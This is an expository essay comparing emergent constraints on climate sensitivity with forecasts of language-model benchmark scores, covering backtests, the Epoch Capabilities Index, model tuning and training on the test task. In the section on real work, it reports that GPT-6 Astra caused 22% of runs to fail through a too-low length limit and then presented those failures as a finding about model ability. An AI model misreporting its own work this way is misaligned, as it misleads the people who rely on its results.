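Sherwood and colleagues refitted 17 predictors of ECS itself with one standard method, using CMIP3 and CMIP5 models together. The central estimates ranged from 2.8 to just over 4.1 °C and averaged 3.6 °C. They then repeated the regressions with λ as the target, because present-day clouds and temperatures are related to feedbacks and not to the heating from carbon dioxide. The average λ was 1.01. Dropping the predictors that had failed the tests by Caldwell and colleagues changed this average by no more than 0.05.

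The team had difficulty choosing an error for λ. The 17 estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.14, but the team used 0.6. They suspected that researchers had chosen the details of their predictors, knowingly or not, to improve the correlation. They also noted that each constraint assumes the climate models are complete and unbiased in every respect except the predictor.

That choice determines how much the constraints can affect the estimate. Combining a λ of 1.01 ± 0.14 with the feedback evidence would give 1.04, or an ECS of about 3.9 °C, and the feedback evidence would have little effect. With an error of 0.6, the combined λ is 1.20 and ECS is about 3.3 °C, before adding evidence from recent warming and ancient climates. The team did not derive 0.6 from data, and they describe the way they built this likelihood as ad hoc.

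This was one of three reasons for keeping the constraints out of the main calculation. The other two were that many of them had no confirmed mechanism or had not held up across ensembles, and that nobody knew how much they repeated the feedback evidence. The team decided to leave them out before anyone had refitted the 11 constraints on CMIP6, so the failures that followed did not influence the decision.

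Even the small effect in the table may be slightly too large. A λ of 1.01 and a heating of 4.0 watts imply an ECS of 4.0 °C, but the same predictors gave 3.6 °C when regressed on ECS directly. This is likely because the 4.0 watts comes from a method that gives values about 15% higher than the 150-year runs from which modellers calculate λ, a mismatch the team mentions elsewhere. The team reasonably ignored it for the feedback evidence, where only some of the values come from climate models, but it matters more for the emergent constraints, where all of them do.

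The team also uses the constraints in its verbal argument against a very low ECS. It writes that for ECS to be 1.5 °C or less, low clouds would probably have to counteract warming, which would mean that the emergent constraints were wrong. Satellite measurements and detailed cloud simulations also provide evidence against such a cloud effect, so the argument would hold without the constraints.

### Counting the same evidence twice

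Sherwood and colleagues explain double counting with the example of a thermometer that has a typical error of 2 °C. Two readings from different kinds of thermometer reduce the error to 1.4 °C, but a second reading from the same thermometer leaves it at 2 °C because it has the same error as the first.

The team concluded that emergent constraints were not wholly dependent on the feedback evidence and probably not wholly independent of it either. Both use climate models and some of the same observations of tropical low clouds, but their methods are very different, and some constraints use quantities that play no part in the feedback assessment.

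How much the constraints reduce the error depends on how strongly their errors are correlated with those of the feedback evidence. The feedback evidence alone has an error of 0.44. Adding the constraints reduces this to 0.35 if the errors are independent, but only to 0.42 if they have a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of about 0.73, the best weight for the constraints is zero. When the team added the constraints as a test, they assumed full independence to find the largest effect the constraints could have.

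The main lines of evidence can also overlap. Modellers know how much the Earth has warmed and may have discarded models that disagreed, so a climate model's feedbacks are not fully independent of the temperature record. Partly for this reason, the team based its estimate of each feedback on several kinds of evidence. An emergent constraint is less protected from this overlap because its regression uses whatever ensemble the modelling centres have produced.

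The team worried most about the warming pattern in the Pacific. If the pattern is a lasting response to carbon dioxide, both the feedback evidence and the correction to recent warming are wrong in the same direction. The team estimated the effect of this shared error using only those two lines of evidence. The 90% range widened modestly, from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C, because most of the error in each line is independent of the other. Some other shared errors partly cancel because they would raise the estimate from one line and lower the estimate from another.

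### The IPCC's wider list

In *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2021 report, Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues credit progress on ECS to four lines of evidence: feedback processes, the instrumental record, ancient climates and emergent constraints. Their best estimate is 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. They have high confidence in every limit except 5 °C, in which they have medium confidence. A figure in the IPCC's technical summary shows the separate lines of evidence beside the combined assessment.

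The two assessments hardly differ on individual feedbacks. Forster and colleagues put the total cloud feedback at 0.42 watts per square metre per degree, and the WCRP team put it at 0.45. Both base the low-cloud part of the estimate largely on satellite observations and detailed cloud simulations.

The formal difference between the WCRP review and the IPCC over ECS constraints probably had little effect on the IPCC's range. The constraints moved the limits by 0.1 °C in the WCRP calculation, and the IPCC's limits are all multiples of 0.5 °C.

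There is still a good argument for the IPCC's wider list. Leaving evidence out because nobody knows how much weight it deserves gives it a weight of zero, which is also a judgement. A regression on total λ also includes every feedback that the climate models simulate, while a sum of separate feedbacks can miss one.

Sherwood and colleagues checked for a missing feedback in another way, by comparing their total with satellite measurements of how the planet's energy balance varies with temperature from year to year. Several studies gave a λ between 1.13 and 1.25, close to the team's 1.30. However, the result can depend heavily on the years used. In one analysis, the estimate fell from 1.18 for 2001–2013 to 0.27 for 2001–2015. The check also relies on climate models to show that year-to-year feedbacks resemble long-term ones, so it still depends partly on relationships across a model ensemble.

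### Warming since the 1970s

Constraints based on recent warming bear most directly on the transient climate response (TCR), the warming by the time carbon dioxide has doubled. Tokarska et al. (2020) and Nijsse et al. (2020) use warming since the 1970s or 1980s as their predictor. The global cooling effect of air pollution seems to have changed little over that period, which leaves greenhouse gases as the main cause of the trend. CMIP6 suits this method well because its models simulate widely different rates of warming over the same period.

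Sherwood and colleagues accepted that this gives a fairly strong constraint on TCR but had two objections to using it for ECS. First, the effect of air pollution may have changed more than it does in the climate models. Second, the models do not generally reproduce the observed Pacific pattern, so a model could have the right ECS and still have warmed too fast since the 1970s. They kept to the simpler energy calculation for the historical evidence.

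Forster and colleagues cite emergent constraints for TCR as well, together with feedback processes and the instrumental record. Their best estimate is 1.8 °C, with a likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 °C and a very likely range of 1.2 to 2.4 °C, all with high confidence. Double counting is a more obvious concern for TCR than for ECS, because a constraint based on recent warming uses part of the same temperature record as the instrumental evidence.

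The CMIP6 models project a wider range of future warming than the IPCC's assessed range, which draws on several lines of evidence. Forster and colleagues report that some of the most sensitive models fit recent warming and ancient climates less well than models with an ECS between 2 and 5 °C. Counting every model equally would therefore give too much weight to some that probably warm too fast. The IPCC still uses the most sensitive models to study unlikely but very damaging outcomes.

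According to the same chapter, warming over the instrumental record cannot by itself set an upper limit on ECS. This is consistent with giving less weight to the fast-warming models, because they also simulate ancient climates poorly and because a forecast for the next few decades depends more on TCR than on ECS. However, if the eastern Pacific starts to catch up with warming elsewhere, global warming could accelerate beyond the trend since the 1970s.

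The 2026 update of the warming constraint gives almost the same TCR as the IPCC, with a slightly narrower 90% range. The record years 2023 and 2024 hardly changed the constraint. But the update is only partly new evidence, since most of the warming it uses had already happened when the IPCC made its assessment.

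## How capability predictions fared on later language models

The WCRP team and the IPCC had to judge how far to trust the constraints on ECS, whereas AI researchers can usually wait a few months and see how accurate a prediction was.

### Stronger models held out of the fit

The least demanding test uses language models that already exist. Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the 47 weaker models in their table and predicted the scores of the 30 stronger ones. This was a long extrapolation. Llama 3 70B, which had the highest known training compute in the table, used 75 times as much as the cutoff for the fit and 300 times as much as the lower cutoff for arithmetic.

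Three principal components predicted the four supposedly emergent abilities well. Curves fitted only to models that scored slightly above chance often located the steep part correctly. Predictions from training compute had much larger errors and fitted even the weaker models poorly, and predictions from parameter count were worse still.

The components were less accurate on a task that involves phonetic symbols. Ruan and colleagues suspect that none of their benchmarks covers the skill this task needs. Compute predicted the average score on BIG-Bench Hard reasonably well, perhaps because averaging over many tasks evens out their quirks, but it was inaccurate for the unusually efficient Phi models.

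All 30 held-out models were public when the researchers designed the method. Models released later provide a harder test.

### Twenty models that came later

Ruan and colleagues published their fitted equations in May 2024. By 1 September, developers had released 20 more models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B. The equations accurately predicted the new models' results on the emergent tasks. On school mathematics, the forecasts were reasonable and more accurate than forecasts based on compute. They were somewhat off for models that answered without writing out their reasoning.

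This is the same strict kind of test, without refitting, that Simpson and colleagues applied to the jet stream. It took four months, whereas climate scientists wait years for a new ensemble. But many of the new language models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Yi-1.5, were successors to models in the original fit, much as CMIP6 models descend from CMIP5 ones. Jamba, which combines the standard transformer design with another architecture, was a more independent case. The test period also ended less than two weeks before OpenAI introduced o1, its first model trained to reason at length, so the test included no models of that kind.

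The team also fitted curves to three harder benchmarks, GPQA, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard, and their predictions for the larger models were again more accurate than those based on compute. They left out two other hard benchmarks on which the existing open models had made little progress. This was sensible, because scores that are all near zero don't show where improvement will begin, but it means the good results apply only to tasks that some models can already partly do.

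The agent forecasts rest on much less evidence, because the researchers held out only GPT-4 and, on one of the two tests, Claude 2. The predictions were close, but even a method with a typical error of 15 points would land within 5 points of a single score about one time in four. The predictor was also less reliable for these models. Most of their benchmark scores came from the developers' own reports, and the researchers had to estimate Claude 2's missing HellaSwag and Winogrande scores.

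### Averages and single tasks

An older set of backtests, summarised in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), measured how much harder single tasks are to predict than averages. David Owen published the work as a full paper in 2024. The data covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, all now outdated. Owen estimated each model's text-prediction error from its size and training data, then calculated the compute that a well-balanced model would need to reach the same error. Leaving out the models with the most compute, Owen fitted an S-shaped curve from this adjusted compute to benchmark scores and used it to predict the scores of the omitted models.

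Predictions of the average score on a collection of tasks were off by an average of 6 percentage points across a tenfold increase in compute. The error was below 10% on more than half of individual tasks but much larger on a minority, especially those scored as multiple choice. The curves still beat both chance and simply predicting each task's average.

Averaging predictions across tasks reduces only the errors that differ from task to task. Suppose the predictions for 20 tasks each have a typical error of 15 points. If the errors are unrelated, the average has a typical error of 15/√20, or 3.4 points. If the tasks share half of the error variance, the average has a typical error of 10.9 points. Faster progress on every task would produce a shared error, which adding more tasks would not reduce. An accurate average also doesn't help much in predicting whether a model will acquire one particular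 dangerous skill.

Scores on some individual tasks do not follow an S-shaped curve. Hu and colleagues tried to predict them without assuming any shape. They trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, on the histories of 144 training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. It forecasts the rest of a new run's scores from those in the first fifth of training and from how well the partly trained model predicts individual words. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. It also correctly predicted which of two runs would finish ahead in 77% of pairs, compared with 64% for S-shaped curves.

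The S-shaped curves had one advantage in this comparison, because they received the true text-prediction error at the later date and only had to convert it into a score. But unlike NeuNeu, they did not use the new run's own early scores. About 90% of the improvement came from switching to a network that used those scores, and about 10% came from the information about individual words. Some of that 90% may therefore come from the early scores rather than from dropping the assumption of an S-shape.

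NeuNeu's forecasts included ranges, which are useful when tasks differ so much. Its 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the actual scores. The S-shaped curves had about four times as much error on new architectures as on familiar ones, while NeuNeu remained clearly more accurate. These tests covered only forecasts for the rest of a training run, on multiple-choice tasks and with models of up to 12 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about forecasting how next year's frontier model will score on an agent test.

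Simple curves can work well if the training recipe stays fixed. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports an average prediction error of 2.0 points on 12 benchmarks for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of any model in the fit. The errors ranged from 0.5 points on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K. Predicting accuracy directly from compute also worked better than predicting an intermediate quantity first, because the two-step method adds the errors of both steps.

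### Boundaries over time

Curves can also go out of date for models no larger than the ones they were fitted to. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* checks for this by comparing each period's 98th-percentile boundary with the next period's models, at amounts of compute found in both periods. Most periods lasted three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models at or below the old boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

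A tolerance of two percentage points is loose for a boundary meant to cover 98% of models. If coverage falls to 96%, 4% of the new models exceed the boundary, twice the intended share. Coverage can never be more than two points too high, even if the boundary lies far above every model. Pinball loss would show that error because it depends on how far the scores are from the boundary. Averaged over all six benchmarks, this loss on newer models was 21% lower for the compute-based boundary than for a flat line that ignored compute. Compute is therefore informative, but other factors determine much of a finished model's score.

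The main exception was the hardest MATH questions, where the boundary kept rising. IFEval was a lesser exception, as its earliest boundary was somewhat too low. The researchers then tested about 2,400 additional open models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The best of them mostly stayed under the old boundaries. MATH was again the main exception, and its boundary rose mainly among models with the most pre-training compute.

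In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH between the earliest and latest dates in the data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. The rise on MMLU-Pro is consistent with its stable compute boundary, because developers can use more compute on a model of the same size by training it on far more text. On MATH, the boundary moved even at the same compute, possibly because of better reasoning training or training directed at the benchmark.

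The rise in mathematics resembles what happened to cloud-based constraints in CMIP6. In both cases, models gained a new way to reach a high Y that the old predictor did not capture. But the failure for language models showed up in the next quarter's data, and analysts could refit the boundary immediately.

### A forecast with a date on it

All these tests use a measured X. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) also had to predict X, because they wanted to know how well agents would do in January 2026. They first compared six methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups and predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. This table gives the typical error (root mean square) for frontier models.

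| Route to the benchmark score | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Release date, then PC-1 | 8.2 points |
| Release date, then Elo | 9.5 points |
| Compute, then PC-1 | 10.5 points |
| Compute alone | 11.9 points |
| Release date alone | 12.5 points |
| Compute, then Elo | 19.7 points |

An intermediate step helped in three of four cases, but it hurt in the experiments with a fixed recipe. This makes sense if the step helps mainly by capturing differences between recipes. When every model has the same recipe, there are no such differences, and the step only adds error.

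The backtests also show roughly how much each step contributed to the errors. When Pimpale and colleagues supplied the actual Elo rating and predicted only the benchmark score, the typical error was 8.0 points. If the two steps' errors are independent, predicting Elo from the release date added about 5 points (√(9.5² − 8.0²)), and predicting it from compute added about 18. This split is approximate because the 8.0 covers all models, while the other figures cover only frontier models. There were so few frontier models that one or two large errors could account for the 18 points.

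They chose release date and Elo for the real forecast. For each benchmark, they distinguished a simple set-up from the best available one. The simple set-up gave the model a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and let it exchange at most 50 messages. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple set-up and 62% with the best public one.

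| Benchmark | Set-up | Forecast for January 2026 | Expected date of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Simple | 54% | 90% in January 2028 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Best | 87% | 90% in March 2026 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | Simple | 55% | 90% in June 2027 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | Best | 66% | 90% in December 2026 |
| RE-Bench (AI research) | Simple | 0.73 | 1.0, the level of human experts, in December 2026 |

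The RE-Bench forecast, which relied on results for only eight models, was very hard to prove wrong because its 95% range for reaching the experts' level ran from August 2025 to May 2033. The range for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified with the best set-up was much narrower, from October 2025 to September 2027.

By January 2026, the best published scores on SWE-bench Verified were just above 80%, including the 80.9% Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.5 the previous November. The forecast of 87% was about 6 points too high, which is less than the method's typical error in the backtests. The forecast for simple set-ups was much less accurate. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 74% on the SWE-bench team's leaderboard for a minimal agent with only a command line, 20 points above the forecast.

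Because both forecasts used the same predicted Elo, an error in that prediction alone would have made them both too high or both too low. One was too high and the other too low, so at least one of the curves from Elo to benchmark score must have been wrong. The minimal agent was not identical to the one in the forecast, but a gap of 20 points is probably too large for that alone to explain.

The most likely reason is that developers were starting to train models to reason at length, a change that Pimpale and colleagues named as a threat to their forecasts. They had fitted almost all their curves to models that improved through pre-training. They expected the change to make even their forecast for the best set-ups too low, but it didn't. Instead, the gap between simple and best set-ups shrank from 29 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 7. Newer models seem to do on their own much of what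 elaborate set-ups used to add, such as checking their work and trying again.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is now a better option than Elo for forecasters who want a general measure of capability for X. It combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI gives each language model a capability number and each benchmark an S-shaped curve, then fits them all together to the known scores. The units are arbitrary, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

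Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its newsletter of 11 November, it announced a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is more than four months of progress at the earlier pace. Extending the trend would have predicted a score that was too low, but one record can't show whether the pace has changed for good.

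The index is also uncertain by a few points. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave that model a score of 166, not 169. New benchmark results change the fit for every model, which probably explains the three-point revision. That revision is more than half the gap between the two records.

A single number also hides differences between leading models. Lee calculated separate versions of the index for mathematics and software:

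| Language model | Overall | Mathematics | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | | 167 |

The overall index would have wrongly predicted which of the two models was better at writing software. It distinguishes models released a year apart much more reliably, because scores rise by 14 points a year, which is several times these gaps.

### Index scores and real work

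Epoch AI has also tested whether models that lead its index can do its staff's jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65% of the required items, but a manager would still have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

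The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Typical benchmark tasks rarely give a model the chance to make that mistake.

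The 65% slightly understates how well models do across all the work at Epoch AI. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If evaluators keep dropping tasks that models can do well, the average can stay flat even as models do more of the work.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models, including the two then at the top of the index. None met the standard for employees. The index may still rank models correctly, since two of its highest-scoring models also did best at the work in October. But no score on the index marks the point where work becomes good enough to use.

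### Short waits and short horizons

Climate scientists proposed the Ψ constraint in 2018 and saw it fail in CMIP6 two years later, but they still couldn't tell which ensemble better matched the real Earth. A failed capability forecast is easier to interpret because the forecast is about the new model's score itself. The SWE-bench forecast took less than a year to test, and the result was specific enough to show that a curve had shifted.

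However, predictions can be checked quickly only when they cover a short period. Some of Pimpale and colleagues' test periods lasted only two months, and they note that they have little evidence about longer horizons. By comparison, Hall and Qu's snow relationship still held 16 years after they published it, which is longer than large language models have existed.

Models also approach the maximum score on a benchmark before forecasters can build a record like that. The best agents already scored above 80% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, so a later forecast could be too low by fewer than 20 points. Forecasters then have to move to a harder benchmark and fit a new curve, at first with only a few models that score above zero.

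## What happens when models are optimized on the predictor

Models reach a benchmark's ceiling quickly partly because developers train them to do well on it, since high scores attract customers. The predictor in a capability forecast is therefore also a target. Climate modellers likewise adjust their models to match certain observations, some of which serve as predictors in emergent constraints. Under Goodhart's law, a statistical relationship tends to break down once people try to control one of its variables. Optimization can add differences in X that are unrelated to Y, or remove the differences in X that a regression needs.

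### A toy case

Suppose that every model has some ability A, and that

X = A + E

Y = A + noise

E is targeted effort, meaning work that raises the predictor without affecting the target. The noise has a variance of 0.2, and ability, effort and noise are unrelated to one another. If V_A and V_E are the variances of ability and effort across models, the correlation between X and Y is

V_A / √((V_A + V_E)(V_A + 0.2))

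| Situation | V_A | V_E | Correlation | Slope | Typical error in predicting Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No targeted effort | 1 | 0 | 0.91 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Uneven effort | 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| Similar abilities | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Uneven effort and similar abilities | 0.25 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.63 |

Uneven effort nearly doubles the typical error. When the only change is that abilities become more similar, the correlation falls but the typical error stays the same, because the models have moved closer together along the same line. With both changes, X barely helps predict Y. The typical error is 0.63, compared with 0.67 from guessing the average Y every time.

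Optimizing on X does much less harm when all models improve equally. If every model gains one unit of X, all the points move sideways together, so the correlation stays at 0.91. But a line fitted before the change will predict a Y that is one unit too high for every new model until someone refits it.

The regression fails completely if people adjust each model until X hits a fixed value. They put more effort into models with less ability, so every model ends up with the same X while Y varies as much as before. This is mainly a danger in climate science, where the observed X is the right answer. Language model developers want the highest scores they can get, so scores converge only near a benchmark's ceiling.

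Targeted effort also leads to different errors in the two fields, because the Earth, the case being predicted in climate science, is not tuned. Suppose uneven effort gives a line fitted to climate models a slope of 0.5, and the Earth's X and Y are both one unit above the model average. The line then puts the Earth's Y only half a unit above average. In capability prediction, the new model may itself have been trained for the benchmark, so a line fitted before anyone trained for it would predict too high a Y.

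### How modellers tune a climate model

The formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes contain numbers that neither theory nor measurement fixes exactly. Before releasing a model, a centre adjusts these numbers until the simulation matches a chosen set of observations. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) surveys how centres do this. Modellers generally give priority to the planet's energy balance, which they adjust mainly through the cloud settings. Hourdin and colleagues want centres to document their tuning more systematically and researchers who compare models to take it into account. Otherwise, someone building an emergent constraint can't tell how much of X is E.

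Modellers disagree about whether to tune their models to the warming since the 19th century. Of the 23 who answered a survey in 2014, 35% rated it very important or decisive and 30% would not consider it at all. According to RealClimate, a blog written by climate scientists, about half of modelling groups leave past trends out of their tuning. Many do so to keep the trends as an independent test. But the climate scientist Isaac Held told a journalist that it was "fair to say all models have tuned it".

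Both accounts could be right, because selection can have the same effect as tuning. Sanderson and colleagues note that a model generally has to reproduce the 20th-century temperature record, at least broadly, to join the ensembles that the IPCC uses. A modelling centre that never tuned to the record would probably still not submit a model that missed it badly.

In 2020, Thorsten Mauritsen and Erich Roeckner described how their team at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Germany deliberately tuned its CMIP6 model to match past warming. The team changed the model's cloud feedbacks, aiming for an ECS of about 3 °C. It could instead have adjusted the cooling from air pollution.

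That choice matters for any constraint that uses past warming as X. By the WCRP team's central values, the heating since the 19th century is 1.23 watts per square metre after subtracting what the planet is still absorbing. A model with an ECS of 5 °C would have warmed by 5 × 1.23/4.0, or 1.54 °C, compared with the observed 1.03 °C. Lowering the model's ECS to about 3.3 °C would correct X and also change Y. Adding 0.41 watts per square metre of cooling from pollution would correct X but leave ECS at 5 °C.

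If many centres did the latter, their models would match the temperature record whatever their ECS. This may partly explain why Cox and colleagues found no useful relationship between past warming and ECS. Constraints based on warming since the 1970s are less affected, because cooling from pollution seems to have been fairly steady since then.

Tuning also can't remove errors that come from the equations themselves. Sanderson and colleagues give the example of a model whose best settings for reproducing the Amazon rainforest differ from its best settings for Indonesia's, so any single choice leaves an error in at least one of them. Researchers can easily find emergent constraints in an ensemble made by varying one model's settings, because X and Y both depend on the same few settings, but no version satisfies all the constraints at once. Matching one predictor exactly is therefore poor evidence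 that a model has the right Y. It is safer to reject settings that do badly on several measures and keep versions with different trade-offs.

### Whether constraints could narrow later ensembles

A well-known emergent constraint gives modellers a new reason to tune, because a centre may not want to release a model whose projection lies outside the constrained range. Williamson and colleagues warned in a 2020 review that modellers could steer towards that range, even without meaning to. If they did, the next ensemble would have less spread, so nobody could test the constraint properly on it, and the new models would inherit any error in the original constraint.

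Williamson and colleagues give the example of a centre that adds the nitrogen cycle to its model, which may lower the projected carbon uptake on land. To stay within a constraint derived from models without nitrogen, the centre could exaggerate how much carbon dioxide stimulates plant growth. The projection would look right because two errors cancelled. A good deal of anecdotal evidence already points to such errors, as developers often find that improving one component makes the simulated climate worse until they improve another.

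In 2020 the review reported no case yet of emergent constraints narrowing an ensemble. The range of ECS had widened from CMIP5 to CMIP6, but this was a weak test because centres were already building their CMIP6 models when many of the ECS constraints were published. The German team did aim for a particular ECS, which is close to what the review warned about, but it did so because of the temperature record rather than an emergent constraint.

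The southern jet stream, which Simpson and colleagues studied, is a more suggestive case. CMIP6 models agreed more closely than their predecessors on the jet's current position. Because the slope relating that position to the jet's future shift barely changed, the closer agreement alone should have narrowed the spread in the projected shift. It didn't, so other sources of disagreement must have grown. Tuning could have moved the simulated jets without correcting whatever controls their future shift, or the new models could differ in new ways, as they do for clouds. The published correlations aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

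### Training on the test task

Developers of language models have more ways to raise X. They can include a benchmark's own questions in the training data, which nearly everyone regards as cheating. They can also use what they know about a benchmark to prepare a model for the kind of question it contains. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

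Some developers add question-and-answer examples to the pretraining text, or rewrite ordinary text to look more like a test. Others try several data mixtures and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more systematic method. It ranks a subset of the training documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, uses a simple classifier to extend the ranking to the whole collection, and by default keeps the top tenth of the text.

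Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested how much such preparation mattered for 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. All of them are now outdated. The researchers divided the models at November 2023, around when developers began to report these practices, and fitted

accuracy = r + α max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the score from guessing, C is training compute, c is the point where scores start to rise above guessing, and α is the slope after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

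The researchers then fine-tuned every model, or trained it a little further, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Older models improved greatly and newer ones much less. At equal compute, the difference between the two groups was then close to zero on both benchmarks. The MMLU difference stayed close to zero even when the researchers searched for the best fine-tuning settings only for the newer models.

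In a second experiment, the researchers deliberately recreated the gap by fine-tuning copies of the older models. The copies had an advantage over the untouched originals much like that of the newer models, and it disappeared once both groups received the same further training. A classifier given only a model's compute and score could also distinguish newer models from older ones with 65% accuracy on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K. After the older models had trained on 64,000 examples, its accuracy was only about 52%, close to chance.

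Memorized answers are unlikely to explain the gap, because it depended on the format of the questions. Newer models had no advantage on ARC and HellaSwag under the usual method, which selects the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. A large gap appeared when the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does. Switching MMLU to the usual ARC and HellaSwag format removed its gap, so much of the apparent gain in knowledge was skill at multiple-choice tests.

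Fine-tuning did not close every gap. The researchers also tested their fine-tuned models on five harder benchmarks, without adding training data matched to those benchmarks. The gap vanished on GPQA and on MuSR, a reasoning test. On BIG-Bench Hard it shrank by 40% and was no longer statistically significant. It shrank by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on the hardest MATH questions. The training data may have been a poor match, because most of it was four-option questions and MMLU-Pro has ten options. Cutting MMLU-Pro to four options reduced the remaining gap from 2.4 to 1.6 points, and the 1.6-point gap was not statistically significant. But newer models may also have been somewhat better at these tests for other reasons.

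### Consequences for capability forecasts

Preparation for a test harms a forecast only if it raises the predictor X without raising the target Y as much. Better multiple-choice skills will probably help a model on another multiple-choice test, but they may not help it succeed as an agent at all. Whether skill at a test format counts as useful ability or targeted effort therefore depends on what is being forecast.

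Combining benchmarks limits how much optimizing for any one of them can distort the prediction. In the earlier multiplication example, MMLU has a weight of 1.62, so seven extra points on it would raise the index by 0.11 and the predicted accuracy from 82% to 83%. In a regression on MMLU alone, with a slope of 0.9, the same gain would raise the prediction by 6 points. Combining benchmarks helps much less if developers prepare for most of them at once.

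Developers who care about rank have a reason to train on benchmark datasets. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compares a set of benchmarks to an election in which each dataset votes on the models, and examines how many datasets a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top. This also matters for forecasting, because the robustness of a composite predictor depends on how many of its components nobody has targeted.

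Leading models have meanwhile become closer in strength. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that the rating gap between the top and tenth-ranked models on LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, fell by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. The gap between the top and fiftieth-ranked models fell by 66%. The toy case with similar abilities halves the standard deviation of ability, a change of about the same size.

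Developers also tended to catch up where they were weakest. When a developer trailed the best rival by 10 more points in a category, its next release tended to improve by 4.8 more points in that category. Raman and colleagues do not claim that leaderboards caused this, and it isn't possible to tell from ratings whether the improvement came from general ability or from work on that category. Some differences lasted, though, and Cohere's models, for example, stayed relatively strong in creative writing.

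### Giving every model the same preparation

If uneven preparation distorts scores, evaluators can prepare every model equally before testing. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, did this for 61 language models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 versions, and compared the resulting rankings with those from ordinary testing.

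Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks' rankings as the share of pairs of models they put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. After equal preparation, the average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means two benchmarks typically agreed on about 88% of pairs of models, up from about 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

The first principal component's share of the variation also rose, from 70% to 86%, and to 93% among Qwen models alone. This suggests that the smaller components partly capture uneven preparation rather than distinct skills. The first component still increased with training compute, which remains a likely common cause of the scores.

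Equal preparation also made benchmark rankings agree better with a more basic measure, how well a model predicts ordinary text, raising the average τ between the two from 0.48 to 0.74. Among base models, text prediction before any fine-tuning had a τ of 0.78 with benchmark results after it, which is good evidence that fine-tuning brought out differences that already existed. Among models that developers had trained to follow instructions, τ was only 0.51.

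Supervised fine-tuning needs suitable training data, and the choice of data can change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its score on 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points. They propose reinforcement learning instead, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The model first practises on one question with a known answer to learn the format. It then practises on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers, earning a reward when it gives the answer that most of its attempts agree on.

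The correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Models trained on test questions could score well by memorizing them, so Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of the MATH problems and compared their scores on the two halves. The scores were nearly the same.

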